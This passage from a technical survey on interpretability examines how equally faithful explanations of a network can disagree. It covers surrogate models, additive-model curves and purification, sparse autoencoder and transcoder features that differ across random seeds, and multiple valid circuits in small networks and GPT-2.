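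With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the error in the sum of the two coefficients by about 40%, but shrinks their difference by only 0.2%. Twenty steps lead from (1, −1) to (1.96, 0.04), and from (−1, 1) to (0.04, 1.96). Both surrogates explain 99.5% of the teacher's variance, but a reader would think from the first that the teacher uses only $x_1$, and from the second that it uses only $x_2$. A couple of thousand more steps would bring both close to (1, 1). But each of those steps would improve the fidelity by only about 0.002 percentage points, so an analyst who stops when the loss has nearly stopped falling would not take them.

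Training for longer works here because the loss has a single minimum. When there are several, as with neural networks, different seeds can lead to different minima. Apicella and colleagues suggest that controlling the random factors may be necessary to make explanations reproducible. Publishing the seed lets others recreate the same surrogate, but it gives no reason to prefer that surrogate to one from another seed. For sparse autoencoders, the choice of activation function also favors some surrogates over others. Circuit discovery involves analytic choices too, such as what to substitute for the disabled components.

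### Additive models that fit equally well but draw different curves

An additive model shows the effect of each input as a curve, which makes it look especially easy to read. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models with nine algorithms on ten data sets, including data on credit fraud, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The four best algorithms had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%.

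Two models of the COMPAS data had almost the same AUC but very different curves for length of stay. The model built from smooth curves (splines) had an AUC of 74.3% and showed risk rising strongly with length of stay. The model fitted with FLAM, an algorithm that penalises jumps and so tends to draw flat lines, had an AUC of 74.2% and showed no effect of length of stay.

Chang and colleagues compared two models that differ in little besides search order. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small trees and takes the inputs in turn, so each can account for some of the remaining error. A variant, EBM-BF, always grows the next tree on the input that reduces the error most. The standard version showed a clear effect of race on reoffending, while the variant showed little or none, even though its AUC was slightly higher (74.5% against 74.3%). They warn that a model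 that uses few inputs can hide bias, because inputs correlated with race, such as zip code, may carry the effect of race instead. The variant also predicted worse for some minority groups, although the largest gap on COMPAS, 6%, comes from only 31 people.

These models were fitted to recorded outcomes, but Chang and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles distillation, replacing the real outcomes with ones generated by a known additive model. Each algorithm recovered the true curves best when the same algorithm had produced the generating model. The tree-based methods showed a sudden jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. No algorithm was best for all five generating models on any of the six data sets.

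In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) distilled neural networks into two kinds of additive surrogate, one built from trees and the other from splines. The two were almost equally faithful on five data sets. Their root mean squared error in reproducing the network was 0.92 for both on bicycle rentals, 0.35 for both on pneumonia deaths, and 1.74 and 1.71 on loan scores. Fidelity therefore gives an analyst almost no reason to prefer one kind, but the experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that the choice could change the curves.

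The curves can still contain information about the network. Tan and colleagues trained one network on medical measurements grouped into ranges, such as normal and high, and fitted the surrogates using the original values. The surrogates' curves had steps at the boundaries of the ranges, which they could only have learned from the network.

### Moving an interaction into the main effects

Additive models often include interactions, terms that depend on two inputs together. Interactions help these models match a network more closely, but the same function can then be written in several ways. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that an analyst can move effects freely between interactions and main effects (the separate effects of each input) without changing any output.

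The loan network is an example. Let $x_1=1$ if the applicant has a steady income and $x_2=1$ if there is no recent default, and let both be 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 for an approval, which requires both conditions. Two ways to write its output are

$$x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_2-\max(x_1,x_2).$$

The first surrogate gives one point for meeting both conditions and nothing for meeting only one. The second gives one point for each condition met, then subtracts one if at least one is met. Both give 1 to applicants who meet both conditions and 0 to everyone else, so no query to the network could distinguish them. Yet they would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether income matters on its own.

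Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the same function is written. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, which equals $-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$. The main effect of $x_1$ is positive in the first form and negative in the second.

The functional ANOVA is a rule that removes this freedom. It requires every interaction to average zero along each of its inputs, so that whatever a main effect can express goes into the main effect. Lengerich and colleagues call the process of getting there purification. For the loan network, the interaction table starts with a 1 for applicants who meet both conditions and 0 in the other three cells. If all four combinations are equally common, the row for applicants with a steady income has an average of 0.5. The program subtracts 0.5 from both cells in that row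 and adds it to the main effect of income. Then it does the same for the columns. At the end, the constants left in the main effects move into an overall intercept. The result is

$$x_1x_2=0.25+0.5(x_1-0.5)+0.5(x_2-0.5)+(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5),$$

in which each condition is worth half a point. When some combinations are more common than others, the program may have to repeat the passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move shrinks quickly.

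The answer is now unique, but only for a given distribution of inputs, as *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also notes. If 60% of applicants have a steady income and 80% have no recent default, independently, the main effect is 0.8 for income and 0.6 for defaults. Swapping the percentages swaps the effects. Each of Park and colleagues' two forms is also correct for some distribution, apart from a constant. If the inputs are independent and $x_1$ averages zero, the first is the purified form when $x_2$ averages zero, and the second is when $x_2$ averages −2.

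Lengerich and colleagues tested how much this matters for a real surrogate by fitting additive models to imitate the COMPAS risk score. Many of the main effects in a boosted-tree model without interactions had the opposite sign to those in the other models. A boosted-tree model with interactions agreed much better with the others after purification. Changing the distribution used for purification altered the strength of the effects considerably, though the paper is inconsistent on whether this ever changed a sign.

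A rule that selects a single answer also makes refits more alike. Park and colleagues built a neural network whose components automatically satisfy the zero-average condition, and compared it with two earlier additive networks on nine data sets. When they varied the training data and starting weights, its components changed the least on all nine data sets for models with interactions, and on eight for models without.

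The decomposition may be a good summary of networks whose behaviour comes mostly from main effects and pairwise interactions. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) applied it to trained models, including a neural network, and found that these terms reproduced more than 80% of the output variation on every data set. Its estimates agreed most closely with those of another method at input values where data were plentiful.

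### Is simplicity a good reason to prefer one surrogate?

A simplicity penalty is a defensible preference because people have to read the surrogate. If a tree with four leaves is as faithful as one with thirty, the smaller tree is easier to check and harder to misread. The statistical argument for simple models, that they are less likely to fit noise, is weaker here because a teacher's labels contain no noise.

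Treating the preference as evidence about the network can lead to false conclusions. Suppose the teacher had been $2x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, with the same correlated inputs. The squared penalty of 0.4 then gives weights of 0.86 and 0.81, with a fidelity of 96.7%. For the teacher $x_1+x_2$, it gave 0.83 and 0.83. The analyst would report in both cases that the network relies about equally on the two inputs, which is false for the teacher $2x_1$.

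The absolute-value penalty does better if it weights both inputs equally. It then gives (1.80, 0) for the teacher that ignores $x_2$ and (0.90, 0.90) for the one that uses both, which is the right pattern each time. But with the 10% heavier penalty on $x_1$, it gets both wrong, giving (0.89, 0.89) for the teacher that ignores $x_2$ and (0, 1.79) for the one that uses both equally. All four surrogates explain at least 98% of their teacher's variance, so the analyst could not have detected the errors from the fidelity scores. A penalty could count as weak evidence if the analyst had independent grounds to think that the network has the same bias, for instance because its developers trained it with a similar penalty.

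A rule that always gives the same answer can still give a wrong one. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated outcomes from a formula that contains the input $x_5$ but not $x_3$, where $x_5$ is nearly the square of $x_3$. Additive models given the formula's three inputs had a typical error of 0.528, and models given $x_3$ in place of $x_5$ had 0.539. This difference was no larger than the variation between random seeds. A rule that always kept $x_3$ would be consistent but wrong about the formula. Zhang and colleagues think such a rule may be enough when the goal is to automate a decision predictably, but not when the goal is to understand the data.

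An organisation that cares how its network appears could also choose whichever equally faithful surrogate suits it best. Zhang and colleagues prefer to give experts several good models instead of one and let them judge which inputs make sense. With surrogates, though, experts would be judging from their knowledge of lending or medicine, and the network may rely on something no expert would consider sensible. People often want an explanation of the network to find that out.

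## Do sparse autoencoders trained on one network find the same features each time?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network usually have only some features in common. When researchers have trained pairs with different random seeds, the share of features found by both has ranged from under 5% to over 90%, depending on the SAE's size, how it enforces sparsity, and what the researchers count as the same feature.

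An SAE is a surrogate for a network's activations at one point in the network, and people read its features as a list of what the network represents there. If retraining the SAE with a different random seed gives a different list with about the same fidelity, it is unclear which list, if either, describes the network.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the network and record the activity at one layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word) this is a list of numbers $a$, which in the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 entries. The encoder turns $a$ into a much longer list of coefficients, one per feature:

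$$c=\sigma(Wa+w).$$

Here $W$ and $w$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most coefficients to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the few features that remain active, $\hat a=b+\sum_i c_i d_i$. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\alpha\sum_i c_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the absolute-value penalty from the lasso, usually called the L1 penalty here. It is written without absolute-value signs because the coefficients are never negative. Each direction $d_i$ has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making its directions longer and its coefficients smaller.

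SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative coefficients to zero and uses an L1 penalty to push small ones to zero. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets coefficients below it to zero.

Here the teacher is the layer's activity, usually recorded on real text instead of pseudo-data. Researchers measure fidelity as the share of the variation in the activity that the SAE reproduces. They can also put the reconstruction back into the network and check how much worse the network predicts the next token. The Rashomon set contains every SAE of a given size and sparsity whose reconstruction error is close to the best. Training with a new seed produces another candidate for that set.

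### When two features count as the same

The features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most studies call two features the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

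Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine as high as 0.7 when there are hundreds of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one run's features at random before comparing them with another run's, and no pair reached 0.7.

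Some researchers pair the features one to one, using an algorithm that maximises the total similarity, while others take each feature's nearest neighbour in the other run. This choice hardly affects the results, which depend more on which vectors have to match. Every feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W$), which helps determine when the feature switches on, and a decoder vector ($d_i$), which the feature adds to the reconstruction. Some studies compare only the decoder vectors, while stricter ones require both to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a measure of each kind for the same SAEs.

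### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both of two runs. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other run.

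On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each had 42% of them in common. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activates it, then scored how well the explanation predicted where else the feature would fire. Features that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its best available match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else.

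Features recurred less often across training runs in larger SAEs and in SAEs that allowed more active features per token, and more often with longer training. They also recurred more often in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred, so researchers who switched to TopK for its better reconstruction may have lost some repeatability without noticing.

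An analyst could easily miss differences in features because reconstruction levels off long before the features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed the network's activity almost as well as the reference. But for one type of SAE on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. An analyst who stopped at 50 million tokens because fidelity had levelled off would therefore have a mostly different list of features from the one found with 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues don't report what share of features two 500-million-token runs would have in common, but it is probably well below 100%.

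### Ninety-six runs on one layer

With only two runs, a researcher can't tell a feature that recurs half the time from one that nearly always recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's decoder vector. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

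The average combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

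To test how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Four unstable features together fire more often than one stable feature, so this ratio should, if anything, make the unstable group look more important. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or the network's next-token predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

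Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. Explanations of unstable features often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Explanations of stable features more often describe a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of the explanations of stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the explanations, it sorted 88 of 100 into the right group.

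It is tempting to set the 75% beside the 30% of Paulo and Belrose and conclude that the problem has shrunk. Both figures estimate how likely a feature is to turn up in one other run, but almost everything else differs:

| Network and activity imitated | Features | Vectors that must match | Features found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, a feedforward layer | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
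| Pythia 160M, a feedforward layer | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2, the running total that all layers add to | 16,384 | decoder only | about 75% |

The rule for GPT-2 is easier to pass, its SAEs are an eighth of the size of those for Llama, and the activity comes from a different place in a different network. Any of these could explain part of the gap. Size can have a large effect. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features found again under a new seed was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest SAEs also allowed twice as many active features. The effect varies, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues made their GPT-2 SAEs four times as large, the stable share at layer 7 hardly changed, but with larger SAEs on the seventh layer of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%.

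Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their runs on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match. If the order also changed, as it would between two independent research groups, the overlap could be lower.

### Several sets of directions for one plane

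Features that don't recur could be noise, or they could be different descriptions of the same thing. The second possibility is easiest to see in two dimensions.

Suppose part of a layer's activity lies in a plane and is spread evenly in every direction, and an SAE has three features to describe it. One run learns directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. In both runs, every point in the plane lies either along one of the directions or between two neighbouring ones, so at most two active features rebuild it exactly. For points at a distance of 2 from the centre, the coefficients are:

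| Where the activity points | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 on the 0° feature | 2 on 60° and 2 on 300° |
| 30° | 2.31 on 0° and 1.15 on 120° | 2.31 on 60° and 1.15 on 300° |
| 60° | 2 on 0° and 2 on 120° | 2 on the 60° feature |

Both runs have zero reconstruction error. Each describes some points more simply than the other does, but averaged over the plane they use the same number of features and have the same L1 penalty. The nearest directions in the two runs are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual rule the runs share no features. Any other rotation of the three directions works just as well, and more text wouldn't help to choose among the rotations.

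The features would be easier to pin down if the network's activity weren't spread evenly. If the network used three concepts that seldom occur together, most activity would lie along three particular directions. Features pointing in those directions would need one coefficient where any others need two, so the sparsity rule would favour them. The SAE would then be identifiable, meaning that only one set of features meets the stated criteria, ignoring their order. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but they assume identifiability, so their proof doesn't show whether real networks meet this condition.

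Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2. They computed the directions that best summarise one run's unstable features as a group. These directions also accurately described the unstable features of another run, even though the individual features did not match. The runs reproduced the same subspace (a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions) but divided it into different features.

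But this subspace is far larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 615 for an equal number of stable features. A random direction would have about 59% of its squared length inside any given 450-dimensional subspace, so some of the agreement between runs would occur by chance.

They also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features they learned in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the runs agreed on the plane itself far better than chance. So when SAE features fail to recur, there may still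 be real features that training couldn't single out.

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions recurred across runs more than isolated features did. They had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find an isolated feature but could place several similar directions in a crowded region in many ways. How close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours predicted its stability better than any of the five other properties they measured, including how often it fires.

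A crowded feature can pass the 0.7 test just because some direction in the other run is nearby. In the plane above, if a second run turned its three directions by a random angle, all three would pass about 76% of the time, although no direction in the plane is special. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched features fire. The activity of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none, so the matches appear to be real. The subspace explanation can still hold for features that fail to match. Gerasimov and colleagues offer it as one mechanism and don't claim it for every unstable feature.

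### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but is trained on a different task. A feedforward layer passes a list of numbers through thousands of units called neurons and combines their activity into an output. An SAE trained on that layer's output takes the output and is trained to reproduce it. A transcoder takes the layer's input and is trained to predict its output, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes. It therefore imitates what the layer does, much as a distilled tree imitates a whole network.

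One might hope that this makes transcoder features more repeatable, since the layer computes one definite function. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, requiring both vectors to match at 0.7:

| Features in each transcoder | Found in both runs | Of those, near-copies of one neuron |
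|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 (30%) | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 (13%) | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 (2%) | 10,500 |

A transcoder 32 times as large had little more than twice as many repeatable features. At most sizes, the majority of these were near-copies of single neurons, which every run can find because the neurons are part of the network itself. Many of the other features had hardly been trained. Their encoder vectors had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of the near-copies had moved to almost a right angle from theirs. Features that stay close to a random start will differ between runs.

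The number of features shared between runs depends on the sparsity rule. With about 262,000 features, a JumpReLU transcoder shared 67,000 between runs, compared with 21,000 for TopK. Only about 13,000 of the JumpReLU features were near-copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what the remaining shared features are. These counts come from one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with two runs per setting.

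An SAE trained on the same layer's output reproduced its features no better than the transcoder did. It had 262,144 features and used a TopK rule, and only 4.8% of its features recurred in a second run. Most of the recurring features again followed single neurons, so the transcoder's different task doesn't explain the low overlap for this layer.

An SAE's training objective can affect whether it finds similar features each time. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SAEs, trained to reproduce a layer's activity, with SAEs trained only to preserve the network's final predictions. The second kind needed about 28 active features per token, compared with 69, for the same quality of prediction. But their features varied a great deal between random seeds, while those of the ordinary SAEs stayed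 similar. Also training them to match the activity in later layers made their features repeatable. Many sets of features can apparently lead to the same predictions by different routes through the network.

### Plausible explanations from a random network

A plausible explanation of an SAE feature doesn't show that the network learned that feature. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random, untrained weights, and that the resulting features could also receive plausible automatic explanations. Because an untrained network has learned nothing about language, the patterns can come only from the text and from how the network's random weights transform it.

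Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this with an untrained GPT-2. The SAE's features could again score highly for interpretability, but hardly any recurred across seeds, whereas a large share did on the trained GPT-2. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a failure that reading the explanations would not have.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to get more repeatable features is to change the sparsity rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, all with 16,384 features:

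| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE had almost no unstable features, but it left 16.7% of the variation unexplained, about one and a half times as much as the TopK SAE with 64 active features. HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to reconstruct the activity at several levels of sparsity, lost less reconstruction accuracy. JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable features as TopK and explained almost as much of the variation. Changing the loss to give errors more weight in directions where the activity varies little also reduced instability, but it made the reconstruction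 much worse.

Another approach is to train several SAEs and pool the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary SAE. Its explanations scored slightly better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that switch features off to remove a concept.

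The main drawback of pooling is the computing needed for the extra runs. Pooling also discards features that only a few runs find, some of which may be useful. During the further training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

Other methods restrict what the SAE may learn. Archetypal SAEs (Fel and colleagues, 2025) tie each feature to typical examples from the training data. They were designed for image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Wang and colleagues (2025) order the features so that the first few must reconstruct the activity as well as they can, then a larger group, and so on. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method that sorts features into groups and adjusts each group until it fires at a set rate, and compares the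 method's consistency across three seeds with TopK's. Ordering or grouping features adds an assumption about how a network organises its concepts, and if that assumption is wrong, every run may agree on the wrong features.

Agreement between runs can also partly reflect a shared starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders faster by first setting each feature's encoder near a neuron. After training, 92% of the encoders had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start.

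### A useful decomposition, or a requirement?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. On this view, two SAEs can divide the same activity differently, and a researcher can use whichever helps. Repeatability matters little if the aim is, for example, to find a feature that detects a topic. Ghosh and colleagues found that single features from SAEs trained on 5 million tokens identified given concepts about as well as those from the 500-million-token reference, even though the SAEs had learned different features. Some findings about a network may also hold when the features change. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies neural networks that solve physics equations, matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 across SAE seeds. The paper nevertheless reports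 that its measure of how causal effects are localised was stable when the physics networks themselves were retrained.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the goals of interpretability research, instead argues that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs and report it alongside reconstruction. In its experiments on artificial data with known features, runs agreed more when the SAEs recovered those features better. The paper infers that when independent runs disagree, the SAE is unlikely to have found a well-defined set of true features.

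The case for requiring consistency across runs is strongest when someone wants to draw a conclusion from the whole list of features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of verifying safety properties, such as that a model will never lie, by enumerating all its features. If about a third of the features in each run appear in none of eight others, the absence of a worrying feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Several runs would make the search more thorough, but Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features unique to one run falls only slowly as they add seeds.

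Agreement between SAEs is weaker evidence that their features are right than disagreement is that they are wrong. ReLU SAEs agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do, but they describe the network's activity less accurately, and a shared starting point can produce agreement on its own. Even when two features fire on the same words, they may not do the same thing in the network's computation. Lim and colleagues note that researchers would have to intervene on the features to find out.

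## Does a network's behaviour have a single circuit that explains it?

A network's behaviour usually does not have a single circuit that explains it. Researchers who have looked for a second circuit that reproduces the same behaviour have generally found one, and in small networks they have found thousands. They disagree about whether circuits made of different parts also do different things.

### How researchers score a circuit

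To make a circuit, researchers draw the network as a graph in which each node is a component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information from one word to another). Each edge carries one component's output to a later component. They keep some of the edges, disable the rest and run what remains on a set of inputs $X$. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, score the result by its circuit error,

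$$1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1[S(x)=g(x)],$$

where $S$ is the circuit and $g$ the full network. This is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so a circuit error of zero is perfect fidelity.

When a researcher disables an edge, the component it feeds must still receive some value. Some researchers supply zero, some an average over many inputs, and some the value from a different input, which is called resampling. This choice can determine what counts as part of the circuit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activity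 on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depends on, and there was no sign that they held information about a particular city. They would therefore count as part of the circuit under zeroing but not under resampling.

### Every circuit in a very small network

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check completely. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested the two strategies researchers use to explain larger networks.

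The strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" starts by finding a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They chose a cut-off that turned the neuron's activity into a 0 or a 1, and checked whether a gate applied to the neurons feeding into it gave the same values. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations in which every neuron passed this check, or about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

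In the "what-then-where" strategy, we start with an algorithm and look for a part of the network that carries it out. For example, XOR is "A or B, but not both". Suppose we suspect that one neuron computes "A or B" and another computes "both". We run the network on the inputs (0, 0), but replace the first neuron's activity with its activity from a run on (0, 1). In the algorithm, the same swap makes "A or B" true and leaves "both" false, so the network's output should change to 1. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs to try for each intermediate step. The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

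Intervening on the network is a stricter test than only observing it. But Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, not counting placements contained in larger ones. Both algorithms had perfect placements, so the test did not single out one algorithm or one location.

### One neuron read as two different gates

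A second XOR network of the same size shows how readings of one circuit can conflict. The network had 59 perfect circuits, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of them. In the first reading, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes NAND ("not both") and its neighbour computes NOR ("neither"). In the thirteenth, the two functions are swapped. In both readings, the rest of the circuit outputs 1 when NAND is true and NOR is false, which is XOR.

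Both readings work because each neuron's activity has more than two levels. The cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues report for the first of these neurons imply the following:

| Inputs | The neuron's activity | Read with a cut-off of −0.003 | Read with a cut-off of 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one is 1 | between the two cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
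| Resulting gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

The neighbouring neuron has the same pattern with cut-offs of 0.230 and 0.693. A reader can therefore use the low cut-off for either neuron and the high cut-off for the other, and both choices predict every output correctly.

But the large counts exaggerate the variety, because the 24 readings use only six sets of cut-offs. The four readings that share a set differ only in how a gate would respond to combinations that never occur, such as "neither" being true while "not both" is false. They resemble the decision trees that look different but compute the same function. If other circuits follow this pattern, the 535.8 readings per circuit would shrink, but probably not to one.

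Swapping activity can also rule out some readings. In this network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth and found 12 perfect placements, spread across four formulas. All 12 put "both" or its negation in the neighbouring neuron, which fits the thirteenth reading but not the first. The step "A or B" could still go in either of two neurons. These results are only indirect evidence about the circuit, because the swaps were made in the whole network and not in the isolated circuit.

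Logic gates are only one vocabulary for describing a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler model whose output approximates the circuit's, and notes that changing the level of abstraction gives a different interpretation. At one extreme, the interpretation is the circuit itself, which is useless as an explanation.

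### Wider networks and networks with more to do

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search while varying the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. To save time, the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network, so the circuit figures are underestimates.

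Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer trained to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Language models are much wider than these networks and also perform many more tasks, so the two trends work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from these small networks which effect is larger.

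To test whether a larger network also has many valid circuits, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and an output. They could search only the narrow final part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers. The earlier layers as a whole are one such circuit, so the full network has at least 3,209. But all of these come from a few narrow layers, which may be redundant in much the same way as the XOR networks.

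### Looking for a second circuit on purpose

Researchers can't count the circuits in pretrained language models, but they can search for one that differs from a circuit they already have. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 on indirect object identification, probably the most studied task in circuit research. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben handed the bag to", the model should give "Anna" a higher probability than "Ben". Their program learns which edges to keep by balancing task performance against the number of edges. After finding one circuit, they ran the program again with an added penalty for every edge in the first circuit.

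The two reported circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the network's roughly 32,500 edges, and share only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chooses the right name every time. Their overlap is 4.1% by the measure that most of this research uses (shared edges divided by the distinct edges in the two circuits combined).

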